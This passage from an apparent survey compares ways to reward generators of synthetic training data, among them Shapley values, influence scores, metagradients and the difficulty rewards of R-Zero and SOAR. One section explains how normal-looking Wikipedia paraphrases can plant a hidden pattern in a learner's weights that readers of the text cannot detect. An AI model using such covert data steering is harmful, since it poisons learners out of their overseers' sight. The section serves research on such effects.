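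The ReTabSyn paper tested the method on ten datasets, using samples of 32 to 512 rows and averaging TSTR over six kinds of classifier. With 32 to 128 rows, ReTabSyn beat all the other neural generators. In a separate test on census data with only 1% of people in the positive class, its area under the precision–recall curve, a measure suited to rare outcomes, was 0.906. Real training data gave 0.924, and the next best method, SMOTE, which interpolates between neighbouring records, gave 0.891.

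An experiment on a single dataset varied the type of pair:

| Training | AUC on real data | Correlation similarity |
|---|---|---|
| No preference pairs | 0.815 | 0.851 |
| Only feature pairs | 0.821 | 0.888 |
| Only target pairs | 0.843 | 0.862 |
| Both (default) | 0.841 | 0.880 |

Feature pairs produced the best correlations but only a small gain in AUC. A trainer who rewarded correlation similarity would have chosen them. This result fits the argument about the 78 pairs, although the differences are small and the paper describes the default mix here as 50/50, not 70/30.

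The method can distort probabilities because each pair records which label occurred, not how likely it was. In a group of similar patients with a 30% chance of returning, "no return" is the preferred label in about 70% of the target pairs and "return" in about 30%. If ordinary DPO ran to its optimum with the paper's setting of β = 0.1, it would multiply the odds against returning by (0.7/0.3)^10, or about 4,800. A reference generator that correctly gave these patients a 30% chance of returning would end up giving them a chance of about one in 11,000. The most likely label would still be correct, so accuracy might not suffer, but risk estimates based on the data would be badly wrong.

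The actual distortion is probably far smaller, because ReTabSyn penalizes lowering the probability of original values and real training stops well short of the optimum. The hospital's floor on predicted risk for kidney patients could catch a large distortion in that group.

### Evidence that the scores track performance

Ravuri and Vinyals trained image classifiers only on generated images and tested them on real photographs. At a resolution of 128 × 128, BigGAN-deep, a leading GAN at the time, had an FID of 4.22, close to the 1.61 of real images. A non-GAN model that generates images piece by piece had a much worse FID of 46.05. But classifiers trained on the GAN's images were right 40.6% of the time, compared with 54.1% for the other model and 68.8% for real training images. At a higher resolution, a third model also beat the GAN despite a worse FID. Earlier work on smaller GANs had found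 that FID and classification accuracy improved together, so FID may be more reliable within one family of generators than across families.

Results were more favourable on health data. In *Utility Metrics for Evaluating Synthetic Health Data Generation Methods*, El Emam, Mosquera and colleagues (2022) tested whether six similarity scores could rank three generators in the right order on 30 health datasets. All six did significantly better than chance. The published test statistics can be converted into an average rank correlation, where 1 means the order is always right and 0 means chance. When AUC determines the right order, the correlation is 0.63 for the multivariate Hellinger distance, 0.50 and 0.60 for two discriminator scores, and 0.40 for MMD.

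Two features of the study limit its use for training generators. El Emam and colleagues compared very different generators, chosen partly for their differences, while a tuning loop has to compare slightly different versions of one generator. They also cross-validated one logistic regression within the synthetic data and another within the real data, and used the difference between the two AUCs as the outcome instead of TSTR. If a generator turned a protective drug into an equally harmful one, the two AUCs could be identical.

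Later work has more often relied on this result than retested it. *Should we synthesize more than we need*, for example, cites it as the reason for using cluster analysis, one of the six scores.

Chen and Zhong (2025), in *SynQuE*, test how well a score can rank synthetic datasets when the real examples have no labels. Their tests are broader, covering text, images and software agents. For one task they generated 32 sets of financial tweets, using four language models and eight kinds of prompt, and trained a sentiment classifier on each. They compared the ranking by real test performance with the rankings from several scores, including a discriminator, MMD, the spread of the synthetic data around cluster centres, and MAUVE, which measures divergence between texts. They also tested their own score, LENS, in which one language model lists the differences between real and synthetic samples and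 another uses the list to rate how real each sample looks. The table shows average rank correlations.

| Score | Sentiment | Database queries | Images | Web navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| MMD | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.33 | −0.02 |
| Spread | 0.68 | 0.48 | −0.30 | −0.11 |
| MAUVE | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.15 | −0.09 |
| LENS (larger model) | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

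No score worked well on every task, and the best one for sentiment had a correlation of the wrong sign for images. LENS did best on web navigation, as Chen and Zhong stress, but its correlation there was only 0.15, which is weak. That task may have offered little to rank, since each website had only five subsets of data from a single source.

Moderate correlations can still help with selection. For database queries, the three datasets that MAUVE ranked highest gave an average accuracy of 43.8%, compared with 37.8% across all datasets. The scores also depend heavily on the size of the real sample. The discriminator's average correlation rose from 0.16 with 25 real queries to 0.59 with 50. A hospital with few records of a rare disease would face the same problem.

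Other recent findings are less favourable. *RoSE* (Cegin, Pecher and colleagues) reports that scores computed from the generated text alone correlate poorly with downstream performance when choosing which language model to use as the generator. *SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026) studied synthetic data for testing AI agents rather than for training, and found that no single metric fully captured its quality.

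TSTR itself did poorly in a study of radio signals, which systems use to recognise people's movements. Gong, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Data Can Speak for Itself*, propose replacing accuracy with the margin, which for an example x with true label y is

z_y(x) − max over i ≠ y of z_i(x)

where z_i(x) is the classifier's confidence in label i. A correct answer at 51% against 49% has a margin of 0.02, and one at 95% against 5% has a margin of 0.90, while accuracy treats them alike. The researchers varied the amount of synthetic data from 10% to 100% of the size of the real dataset, in ten steps, and trained a task model on real and synthetic data together. TSTR accuracy correlated with the task model's performance at r = 0.540 (p = 0.1147), and the margin-based score at r = 0.864 (p = 0.0013).

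With ten points, the usual 95% confidence intervals for these correlations are about −0.14 to 0.87 and 0.51 to 0.97, so the margin's advantage could be due to chance. The experiment also used a few artificially varied datasets, not the output of an optimised generator. These datasets differed in size, whereas tuning normally keeps the size fixed and changes the records' contents.

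## Surrogates that score single records

TSTR, like any score for a whole dataset, gives every record the same reward. If each record contributes independently to the score, the contributions of all the other records act as noise in its reward. With n records, the updates have roughly n times the variance they would have if each record received only its own contribution. The trainer therefore needs about n times as many batches to find the right direction equally well, or about 5,000 times as many for the hospital's 5,000 patients.

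Thrush and colleagues state what a reward r for single records should achieve:

∇ E[ Φ( A(D) ) ] = E[ Σ r(x) · ∇ log π(x) ]

The left side is the direction in which the true objective rises fastest. The right side is the average update when each record x in the dataset D gets its own reward.

If the generator draws its records independently, the leave-one-out difference meets this condition exactly. This reward is the score of the whole dataset minus the score of a learner trained without the record. The subtracted score doesn't depend on the record, so subtracting it reduces the noise in the update without changing its average. But this takes an extra training run for every record, or 5,001 runs per update for the hospital. Leaving out one patient in 5,000 also changes the score so little that the randomness of training can hide the effect. Trainers therefore need an approximation.

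### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. Two research groups applied it to training data in 2019 under the name Data Shapley, as Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, recount. The records are the players, and the winnings are the validation score v(S) of a model trained on a subset S. The value of record i among n records is

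φ_i = (1/n) · Σ [ v(S ∪ i) − v(S) ] / C(n−1, |S|)

The sum runs over all subsets S without record i, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such subsets of the same size as S. Equivalently, the value of record i is the average change in score when it is added, taken over all orders of adding the records one at a time. If an empty dataset scores 0, the records' values add up to the score of the full dataset.

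A nearest-neighbour classifier with K = 1 copies the label of the nearest record. This example has one test case and four records, numbered from nearest to farthest, whose labels are right, wrong, right and wrong. The score is 1 if the nearest record present has the right label, and 0 otherwise.

- Record 1 raises the score from 0 to 1 when it arrives, unless the prediction was already right. That requires record 3 to have arrived and record 2 to be still missing, which happens in one order out of six. The value is 5/6.
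- Record 2 lowers the score from 1 to 0 if it arrives after record 3 and before record 1. This also happens in one order out of six, so the value is −1/6.
- Record 3 raises the score if it arrives before records 1 and 2. The value is 1/3.
- Record 4 never changes the score, so its value is 0.

Nobody can list the orders of 5,000 records, but neighbouring records differ in a simple way. Let a_i be 1 if the label of record i is right and 0 if it is wrong. Swap record i with the next one out, record i + 1, in any order of arrival. The new record in that position contributes something different only if none of the i − 1 nearer records has arrived yet, which is true in a fraction 1/i of the orders, and the difference is then a_i − a_(i+1). The farthest record can affect the score only if it arrives first. So

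φ_n = a_n / n

φ_i = φ_(i+1) + ( a_i − a_(i+1) ) / i

Working inwards from record 4 gives 0, then 0 + 1/3 = 1/3, then 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, then −1/6 + 1 = 5/6, as before.

With several test cases, a record's value is the average of its values for each case. For each test case, the computer sorts the records by distance and makes one pass down the list, without training a model. For most other learners, the trainer has to estimate the values from many training runs. This shortcut makes a Shapley reward practical for tables such as the trial records in *SynRL*. But the values measure how useful each record is to a nearest-neighbour learner, and the hospital's users will fit a regression.

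### What a copy earns

If an exact copy of record 1 is added, the recursion gives 5/12 each to record 1 and its copy, −1/12 to record 2, 1/4 to record 3 and 0 to record 4. The full set already scored 1, so the copy does not raise its score. Yet record 1 and its copy each get a higher value than record 3, the other correct record.

Further copies shrink the values but don't change their order. With m copies, each copy has a value of 1/m − 1/(m+1) + 1/(m+2), while record 3 has a value of 1/(m+2). At ten copies the values are 0.092 and 0.083. A group-based update responds to differences within a group, so it would keep pushing the generator towards the copied record. The leave-one-out difference gives each copy zero, which is the right signal for whether the generator should produce another copy.

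Copies earn so much because the Shapley value averages over all subsets, including those from which the original is missing. The formula for φ_i shows how far this shifts the objective. Let F_k be the expected score of a dataset with k independently drawn records. If the trainer computes Shapley values within each batch of n records and uses them as rewards, the average update is the gradient of

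F_1 + F_2/2 + F_3/3 + … + F_n/n

The hospital cares only about F_5000, which has a weight of 1/5000, while datasets of 70 patients or fewer get more than half of the total weight. Typical patients are the most useful in such small datasets, and rare patients become useful once the data cover the common cases, so this reward probably undervalues rare patients.

### Selecting no better than chance

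Researchers have mostly studied Data Shapley as a way to choose records from a fixed pool, by keeping those with the highest values. Wang and colleagues examined why this works in some studies and fails in others. They consider any rule that sees only the Shapley values and has to decide which of two subsets has the higher score. They prove that

TrueNeg + TruePos ≤ 1

The first term is the rate at which the rule answers correctly when the first subset is at least as good as the second, and the second term is the rate when the first subset is worse. Each rate is taken for the score function that makes it lowest. Guessing by coin flip gives a sum of 1.

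The proof uses the fact that many different score functions produce the same Shapley values. A score function on 20 records consists of more than a million numbers, one for each non-empty subset, and the Shapley calculation reduces them to 20. Wang and colleagues give an example with three data owners and a test set drawn equally from three sources, A, B and C. In the first case, each owner holds data from a different source. In the second, owners 1 and 2 both hold data from A and B, and owner 3 holds data from C. Every owner has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both cases. But in the second case, owners 1 and 2 together score 2/3 while owners 1 and 3 score 1, so the Shapley values can't be used to identify the better pair. The theorem also applies to a rule that uses only leave-one-out values.

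This worst-case result doesn't rule out the values being useful on real data. If replacing a bad record with a clean one never lowers the score, keeping the records with the highest values is provably optimal when the number kept equals the number of clean records. Wang and colleagues tested logistic regressions on real datasets, using 40,000 training runs per dataset to estimate the values. On the original data, the selected records did about as well as random ones. After they flipped a large share of the labels, the selected records came close to or exceeded the best of 50,000 random subsets. They measured success on the same validation data they had used to compute the values, which if anything favours the method.

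These results suggest that a Shapley reward could lose its usefulness during tuning. A poor generator produces both good and bad records, and Shapley values can be used to separate them. As tuning removes the bad records, the batches start to resemble the clean datasets, where high values were hardly better than chance. Neither the theorem nor the experiments involve a generator, so nobody has shown this directly.

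Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, reply that real score functions have more structure than the theorem allows for. A training record usually either helps or hurts the prediction for a given validation case, whatever other records are present. They argue that the values fail because they average over all validation cases, which hides what each record is good at. Their method, NASH, keeps a separate value φ_i,v for each record i and validation case v. It then builds the selected set M one record at a time to maximise

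− Σ_v exp( − λ · Σ_(i in M) φ_i,v )

The exponential flattens out, so a record gains little by helping with cases that the set already handles.

In the second world of the three data owners, owners 1 and 2 each have values of 1/2 for source A, 1/2 for B and 0 for C. Owner 3 has 0, 0 and 1. With λ = 1, the method picks owner 1 or 2 first. If it picks owner 1, adding owner 2 would give an objective of −1.74 and adding owner 3 would give −1.58, so it correctly picks owner 3 next. Computing separate values for each source needs no extra training runs, because every run already shows which validation cases the model gets right.

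In experiments by Tian and colleagues, NASH beat random selection and ordinary Data Shapley at every subset size, for learners ranging from logistic regression to a language model with 7 billion parameters. On some of the language tasks, Data Shapley beat influence functions, which score each record without considering how records interact. Tian and colleagues, too, selected records from fixed pools. Someone training a generator could perhaps adapt their objective by rewarding each record for what it adds to the rest of its batch, which would remove most of the incentive to produce copies.

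### One-step influence scores

An influence function estimates how much a little extra weight on one training record would change the learner's loss on some chosen reference data. Let g be the gradient of the record's loss, G the gradient of the reference loss, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The classical formula for the reduction in reference loss, per unit of weight, is

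Gᵀ H⁻¹ g

For a model with 8 billion parameters, H has 64 billion billion entries. Li, Yu and Xiong (2024), in *Montessori-Instruct*, avoid it by training the student on the record for a single step and measuring what happens:

I(x) = L_ref(m) − L_ref(m′)

L_ref is the loss on the reference data, m is the student before the step, and m′ is the student after it. If the loss falls from 1.200 to 1.195, the record's influence is 0.005. For a small step of ordinary gradient descent with learning rate η, the influence is approximately η times the dot product of G and g. A record scores well if training on it moves the parameters in a direction that also improves the reference answers.

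The score takes no account of the rest of the dataset, so the hundredth copy of a good record earns as much as the first. Li and colleagues deal with this separately, by filtering out instructions that overlap too much with others. Their generator is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that writes instructions and responses for training a chatbot. One round works as follows:

1. The untuned generator writes 1,000 examples to warm up the student.
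2. It then writes four instructions for each prompt and one response to each instruction. After filtering, about 10,000 examples remain.
3. The researchers train the student on each example for one step and record the change in loss on a reference set of instructions with answers by GPT-4.
4. They pair examples that came from the same prompt, one with positive influence (x⁺) and one with negative influence (x⁻). This gives 6,792 preference entries.
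5. DPO trains the generator on the pairs, and the tuned generator writes 10,000 new examples for the student.

With p for the prompt, the DPO loss is

−E[ log σ( β · log( π(x⁺|p) / π_ref(x⁺|p) ) − β · log( π(x⁻|p) / π_ref(x⁻|p) ) ) ]

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. Only the sign of each influence score matters for building a pair.

The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter student. In AlpacaEval, a GPT-4 model compares the student's answers with those of a student trained on the untuned generator's data, so the untuned generator scores 50% by definition. The same GPT-4 model grades MT-Bench conversations out of 10. The remaining tests have fixed answers.

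| Benchmark | Untuned generator | GPT-4o as generator | Tuned, round 1 | Tuned, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, win rate | 50% | 56.39% | 58.59% | 60.23% |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 50% | 54.95% | 54.92% | 56.82% |
| MT-Bench | 6.490 | 5.918 | 6.903 | 7.092 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 62.42 | 63.41 | 62.93 | 63.44 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 31.92 | 30.13 | 29.91 | 31.19 |
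| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 59.98 | 60.58 | 62.97 | 59.98 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 58.76 | 50.42 | 58.76 | 60.05 |
| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 80.93 | 81.42 | 81.22 | 81.98 |

Tuning the generator improved results on AlpacaEval, the benchmark closest to the reference data. It also raised the MT-Bench score by about 9%, although the abstract of the October 2024 version gives 46.24%. The untuned generator's data did best on GPQA. The ARC-Challenge score rose by 3 points in the first round and fell by the same amount in the second. With a smaller student of 1.1 billion parameters, GPT-4o's data produced better scores on MMLU and ARC-Challenge and a slightly higher raw win rate on AlpacaEval.

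The clearest gains came on the two benchmarks graded by a GPT-4 model, and GPT-4 also wrote the reference answers. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect a style that GPT-4 models score highly. The second round continues training the first round's student, so round 1 is the fairer comparison with the untuned generator.

Li and colleagues tested whether influence was the right signal by replacing it in the first round. Preference pairs based on GPT-4o's ratings of each example gave an AlpacaEval win rate of 54.93%, and pairs based on the student's training loss gave 54.99%, compared with 58.59% for influence. Influence also scored higher than both alternatives on MT-Bench and ARC-Challenge. On the other four tests, the differences were below half a point, and GPT-4o's ratings tied with influence on MMLU and scored 0.06 higher on GSM8K. Influence was the best of the three signals overall,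 but each alternative produced more than half of the gain in win rate that influence did.

In another test, the researchers kept the generator's parameters fixed and put the most influential half of the examples into its prompts. The win rate was only 48.14%, so the gain came from training the generator.

An influence score also describes the student at only one point in training. As training went on, the share of upcoming records with positive influence fell, presumably because the student had already learned the material in them. Li and colleagues remeasure influence with the updated student before each new round. However, a generator tuned for the 1.1-billion-parameter student also wrote better training data for four other students with 7 to 9 billion parameters. This is encouraging for a trainer who has to use a small learner in place of the user's large one.

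*Optimsyn* uses influence as a numerical reward for its rubric writer, so larger differences count for more. Its score compares the direction of the reference gradient with the update that Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, would make for the record. Question-and-answer pairs that fail basic validity checks get a fixed penalty. To test the score, the researchers drew random subsets of 2,000 or 4,000 synthetic pairs and trained a model on each. A curve fitted to the subsets' influence scores explained 57% of the variation in test accuracy for the smaller subsets and 54% for the larger ones.

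That is useful evidence, although it concerns subsets of one pool and not the output of successive generators. The medical results need more caution, because the reward used the test questions of MedQA, which was also an evaluation benchmark. The rise on MedQA from 51.45% for the base model to 58.75% does not come from an independent test.

### Metagradients

A metagradient measures the effect of a record through an entire training run. Give each record i a weight w_i that multiplies its loss, train with all weights equal to 1, and take the derivative of the final metric:

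τ_i = ∂Φ( A(w, D) ) / ∂w_i at w = 1

This requires a differentiable metric, such as a loss, and backpropagation through every training step. One training run then provides a reward for every record in the batch.

Unlike a one-step score, the metagradient accounts for what the learner got from the other records. Suppose that k copies of a record teach a single fact, and that the metric is 1 − exp(−W), where W is their total weight. Each copy's metagradient is exp(−k), which is 0.37 when k = 1 and 0.007 when k = 5. The one-step score would be the same for any k, because it always starts from a learner that hasn't seen any of the copies.

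Dataset Policy Gradient, the method of Thrush and colleagues, uses τ_i as the reward for record i. The justification compares the true objective, F, with a surrogate, F′, that keeps the datasets of a fixed generator p and changes the weights of their records:

F′(π, p) = E[ Φ( A( π/p, D ) ) ], with D drawn from p

If π would write some record twice as often as p does, the record gets a weight of 2. By the chain rule, the gradient of F′ at the point where π equals p is

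E[ Σ τ_i · ∇ log π(x_i) ]

This has the form that Thrush and colleagues required of rewards for single records. It leaves open whether following F′ is as good as following F.

Their theorem bounds the distance between the two gradients, for any starting generator, by a constant times

η^(1/4) · B^(−1/2) + √(ηT)

where η is the learner's learning rate, B its batch size and T the number of training steps. Larger batches and smaller learning rates make the approximation better, and longer training makes it worse. The error arises because one record with a weight of 2 is not quite the same as two separate records. The average push on the learner is equal, but the double weight makes training noisier.

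The proof assumes that the learner uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and has a smooth, convex loss, which language models don't have. It also leaves the constant unspecified, so nobody can calculate the error for an actual run. The proof compares two gradients for the same metric Φ, so an accurate gradient raises Φ more efficiently even if Φ is a poor measure of what the user wants.

### SGD and Adam

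The experiments worked with Adam, which the theorem doesn't cover, and mostly failed with SGD. In one set, the generator paraphrased English Wikipedia articles, and the metric was the learner's loss on passages in German, Spanish, French or Italian. The prompts never mentioned another language. The generator learned to write in the target language when the metagradients were computed through Adam, but not when they were computed through SGD, even though the researchers tried up to 14 learning rates. Rewarding similarity between embeddings of the paraphrases and the target passages didn't work reliably either.

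The researchers then trained a Llama model on 10 million tokens from each generator and measured its perplexity on held-out passages. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

| Source of training text | German | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 134 | 204 | 89 | 129 |
| Untuned generator | 141 | 218 | 97 | 145 |
| Embedding-similarity reward | 135 | 207 | 95 | 135 |
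| Metagradients through SGD | 99 | 54 | 48 | 87 |
| Metagradients through Adam | 64 | 31 | 33 | 43 |
| Real passages | 44 | 18 | 22 | 30 |

These figures show that SGD failed only partly. Its generator still wrote in the wrong language, but its text cut the Spanish perplexity by almost three quarters. The researchers trained the final model with Adam in this test, so rewards computed through SGD were of some use even to a model trained with another optimiser. Data from the Adam version was better in all four languages. It also helped a second Llama model that the researchers hadn't tuned the generator for.

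The comparison matters for influence scores because these experiments used a single training step. For one step of SGD, the metagradient reduces to a dot product of gradients, the common approximation to an influence function. This approximation can go wrong with Adam, whose first step moves each parameter by about the learning rate, whether the gradient is 0.5 or 0.005. A record that strengthens a gradient already pointing the right way hardly changes the step, while one that tips an evenly balanced gradient can reverse it, and a dot product can't distinguish these cases. Thrush and colleagues suggest revisiting earlier influence-function results, which typically ignore the optimiser.

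*Montessori-Instruct* is less exposed to this problem because it takes an actual training step and measures the loss. *Optimsyn* builds Adam's update into its formula. Neither accounts for how a record interacts with the rest of its batch.

The theorem is consistent with the failure of SGD. It concerns the accuracy of the gradient for a learner that uses SGD, and an accurate gradient may still be too small or too noisy to improve a generator in a limited number of updates.

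### Ordinary text with a planted pattern

Thrush and colleagues tested how precisely synthetic data could control a learner, using a metric unrelated to language. They compared each weight in a 21 × 21 patch of GPT-2's output layer before and after training. An increase counted as one colour and a decrease as the other, and the metric rewarded a match with a QR code. The generator again wrote paraphrases of Wikipedia articles.

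The generator went through 200 updates, each using 98,304 paraphrases and 96 steps of GPT-2 training. When GPT-2 was trained normally on the tuned generator's text, with all records weighted equally, the changes in its parameters formed a QR code that a phone could scan. The researchers had the compute for only one run, and they didn't run a separate test on unseen articles.

They repeated the idea on a smaller scale with a 6 × 7 image of the number 67, this time with unseen articles. Only the version with Adam and all 96 training steps in the reward got every pixel right, and it needed a second attempt with a different sample of articles. The generator's output still looked like Wikipedia paraphrases. One printed example is a fluent profile of a German rally driver's co-driver.

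This works even if no single paraphrase contains anything strange. An article can be rewritten in many ways, and each choice of words pushes the 42 weights slightly up or down. If the generator consistently favors wordings that push them in the desired direction, the effects add up over tens of thousands of records. The pattern also depends on GPT-2's starting weights, which readers of the text can't see.

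Reading synthetic records can reveal some failures. When the researchers instead rewarded smaller weights in GPT-2's output layer, one generator wrote gibberish that any reader would notice. But the QR code and the 67 show that normal-looking records can have an effect that their content doesn't suggest. A language model that rates records one at a time has the same limit, since its rating is also based only on the text.

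A clinician who reads the hospital's synthetic patient records could find a discharge dated before an admission, but couldn't rule out a slight bias across thousands of plausible records that lowers the predicted risk for kidney patients. To detect that bias, the hospital has to train the users' model on the data and check whether it meets the minimum performance set for those patients.

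## Difficulty scores, learned predictors and measured learner progress

Influence scores and metagradients need the learner's gradients. A generator that writes training problems can use a simpler score, the number of times the learner solves each problem in several attempts. The learner gains little from a problem it always solves, and a problem it never solves gives it no correct attempt to reinforce. A difficulty reward is therefore highest for problems the learner solves only some of the time.

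### Paying for problems the learner half solves

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of one model. One copy, the generator, writes mathematics problems, and the other, the learner, trains on them. Nobody supplies the answers. The learner answers each problem ten times, and its most frequent answer becomes the label. If p̂ is the share of answers that match the label, the reward is

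r = 1 − 2 · | p̂ − 1/2 |

A problem with five matching answers out of ten earns 1, and a problem with nine earns 0.2.

The case for one half comes from the way the learner trains. It gets 1 for an answer that matches the label and 0 for any other, and a group-based update needs differences within the group. R-Zero's learner gives five answers per problem during training. If it succeeds half the time, all five get the same score in 6% of cases. If it succeeds 95% of the time, that happens in 77% of cases, and the problem then has no effect. Huang and colleagues also cite a lower bound on the distance between the learner and an optimal policy:

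KL( learner ‖ optimal ) ≥ p(1 − p) / (2β²)

Here p is the success rate and β is a regularisation constant. The right side is largest at p = 1/2. But the optimal policy in this formula maximises reward, so it always gives the label. If the label is wrong, the bound measures the distance to a model that always gives that wrong answer.

Ambiguous problems can earn the full reward. For example, a generator might produce the question "How many coin tosses does it take on average to get two heads?" The answer is 4 if any two heads count and 6 if they must come in a row. A learner that interprets the question each way half the time splits its answers evenly, so the question earns the full reward of 1. Practice on it teaches the learner only to prefer whichever interpretation won the vote.

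Problems with wrong labels can earn this reward too. Suppose three of ten answers to a hard problem are correct, five make the same mistake, and two are something else. The vote makes the mistaken answer the label, the reward is again 1, and training then reinforces the mistake. Other methods take the label from the generator instead of a vote. *INFUSER* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a problem may then look difficult because its wording is vague, it doesn't match its source document, or the generator's own answer is wrong.

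R-Zero's learner trains only on problems where three to seven of ten answers match. Huang and colleagues expect this filter to remove some badly posed questions, because very low agreement often indicates a badly posed question. The filter should work when the answers scatter widely, but it would keep the coin question, whose evenly split answers fall in the middle of the permitted range.

### How R-Zero's labels changed over the rounds

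The generator and learner alternate, and each round uses new problems. The researchers checked the labels on 200 problems per round, using GPT-4o's answers as ground truth, and ran a separate check with Gemini. The table shows the results for a 4-billion-parameter learner, including its average score on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Round | Labels correct (GPT-4o) | Labels correct (Gemini) | Mathematics average |
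|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 42.6 |
| 1 | 79.0% | 71.0% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69.0% | 56.2% | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.1 |
| 4 | – | 42.2% | 46.5 |

The problems got harder, as intended. The learner from round 1 answered 59% of the first round's problems correctly but only 47% of the third round's. Label accuracy also fell, but the reward could not reflect this because it depends only on agreement. The two judges probably make more mistakes on harder problems too, so their errors may explain part of the decline.

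Huang and colleagues doubt that incorrect labels are the main cause of the drop in round 4. Their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after the first round, when 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model peaked after the third, when 48.8% were correct. They suggest that training only on self-generated data also reduces diversity and amplifies the model's biases.

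The difficulty reward was still useful for a time. In the paper's main comparison, problems from an untrained generator raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average by 2.4 points, and problems from the trained generator raised it by 7.4. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the gains were 3.5 and 5.1 points, so most of its improvement came from practising on self-written problems, not from training the generator. Removing the penalty on similar problems within a batch lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's average by 3.3 points.

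Researchers continue to use and modify this reward. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) keeps both the reward and the repetition penalty. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a bonus for problems on which several versions of the learner disagree, although an ambiguous question could also earn that bonus. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) criticises the reward as a way to teach tool use, because a confused learner doesn't necessarily need a tool.

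### SOAR: paying for measured progress

The difficulty reward has no term for the problems that the user wants solved. SOAR, a method from Sundaram and colleagues, includes those problems by rewarding a teacher (the generator) according to how much a student (the learner) improves on competition problems that were too hard for it.

The teacher writes 64 problems with answers, and the student trains on them briefly. The reward is the resulting change in the student's accuracy on 64 real hard problems, which the teacher never sees. The student then returns to its earlier state. When the average reward over three steps exceeds one percentage point, the best trained student becomes the new starting point, and the researchers keep the problems that produced it.

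The researchers evaluated the kept problems by training fresh students on them together with half of the hard problems, then testing these students on the other half. They measured pass@32, the share of problems that a student solves at least once in 32 attempts. On the hard part of MATH, a collection of competition problems, students trained only on hard problems reached 9.6%. Adding the teacher's problems raised this by 9.3 points. The gain was 4.2 points on the hard part of HARP, another competition collection. Problems made for MATH and HARP also raised scores on a third collection, OlympiadBench, by about 6 and 3 points respectively.

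Students still improved most when they trained on real problems, which were the hard problems plus MATH's 6,750 ordinary training problems. The teacher's problems produced 75% of that gain when the teacher had trained on MATH and 50% when it had trained on HARP.

For comparison, Sundaram and colleagues trained other teachers with the same procedure but rewarded them for moderate difficulty. Students did worse with these teachers' problems on both MATH and HARP. On OlympiadBench, the advantage of rewarding measured progress was less consistent, and one of the two sets of kept problems only matched the difficulty-rewarded teachers. Results also varied widely among the difficulty-rewarded teachers. Some wrote very effective problems, while one of the three produced little or no progress on any collection. With only three teachers, the failure rate is uncertain, but all four progress-rewarded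 teachers tested on each collection gave similar results.

The diversity results may explain the difference. The Vendi score estimates how many distinct ideas a set of problems contains. A set of 128 problems would score 1 if they were identical and 128 if they were completely unrelated.

| Source of 128 problems | Vendi score |
|---|---|
| Untrained teacher | 34.9 |
| Paid for progress on HARP | 34.7 |
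| Paid for progress on MATH | 32.0 |
| Problems kept from SOAR's training | 28.3 |
| Paid for difficulty | 10.8 |

A teacher rewarded for difficulty can keep earning the same reward by repeating one kind of problem that the student solves about half the time. A set of 64 near-copies would probably teach the student less than 64 varied problems, so rewarding the teacher for how much the whole set improves the student discourages this repetition.

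Correct answers mattered less in SOAR than one might expect. A Claude model judged that only 32.8% of the kept problems had fully correct answers, compared with 55% for teachers rewarded for difficulty, though it judged 63% of the kept problems well posed. SOAR's students also train on real problems with correct answers, so they may mainly need the synthetic ones for practice in writing out a coherent solution. Wrong labels are a greater worry in R-Zero, because its learner has no other source of answers to correct its mistakes.

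A difficulty reward needs only a few attempts at each problem, while SOAR averages each reward over several parallel trainings of the student. Sundaram and colleagues name this extra computation as SOAR's main limitation. To check whether more computation alone would help, they gave students four times as many attempts at the hard MATH problems. That raised pass@32 by 2.8 points, less than a third of SOAR's gain, but a full SOAR run probably uses far more computation than this control did.

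### INFUSER: an estimate of progress for each question

INFUSER also ties the reward to the user's problems, but without the repeated training runs. Its generator reads a textbook passage and writes a question with a reference answer. The reward is an influence score like the one in *Optimsyn*, which is high if training on the question would move the learner in a direction that also improves its answers on a development set.

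The development set is a small sample of science questions with verified answers from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level benchmark, and the learner never trains on it. An ambiguous question could earn the full difficulty reward, but training on it would probably move the learner in a direction unrelated to the development questions, so its progress reward would be close to zero. A question with a wrong reference answer could earn a negative progress reward.

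The scores are noisy. The usual group-based update divides each reward's difference from the group average by the spread within the group, so a group whose scores differ only by noise produces as large an update as a group with real differences. Chen and colleagues combine this normalisation with one across the whole batch.

With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, INFUSER had the best average among the compared methods in mathematics, general reasoning, medicine and coding, and the best score on 8 of 14 benchmarks. It improved on the untrained model by more than 20% in relative terms on several benchmarks, including SuperGPQA and the mathematics part of OlympiadBench. SuperGPQA is close to what the reward measured, so the mathematics and coding results are better evidence of general improvement.

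Two comparisons with fixed generators suggest that training the generator matters. For an instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, INFUSER beat a fixed generator on 10 of 13 benchmarks. An 8-billion-parameter generator that kept learning also led to better mathematics and coding results than a frozen 32-billion-parameter reasoning generator.

The comparison with difficulty rewards is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues report that their ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, support every design choice. But INFUSER's lead over R-Zero does not isolate the effect of the reward, because INFUSER also has textbooks and a development set, which R-Zero lacks.

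### PROPEL: predicting the solve rate

PROPEL, the method of Wolf and colleagues, replaces the solver's attempts with a probe, a small classifier that takes a frozen model's activations as input. PROPEL targets a success rate below one half, between one and three successes in eight attempts, following earlier work on self-play for software engineering.

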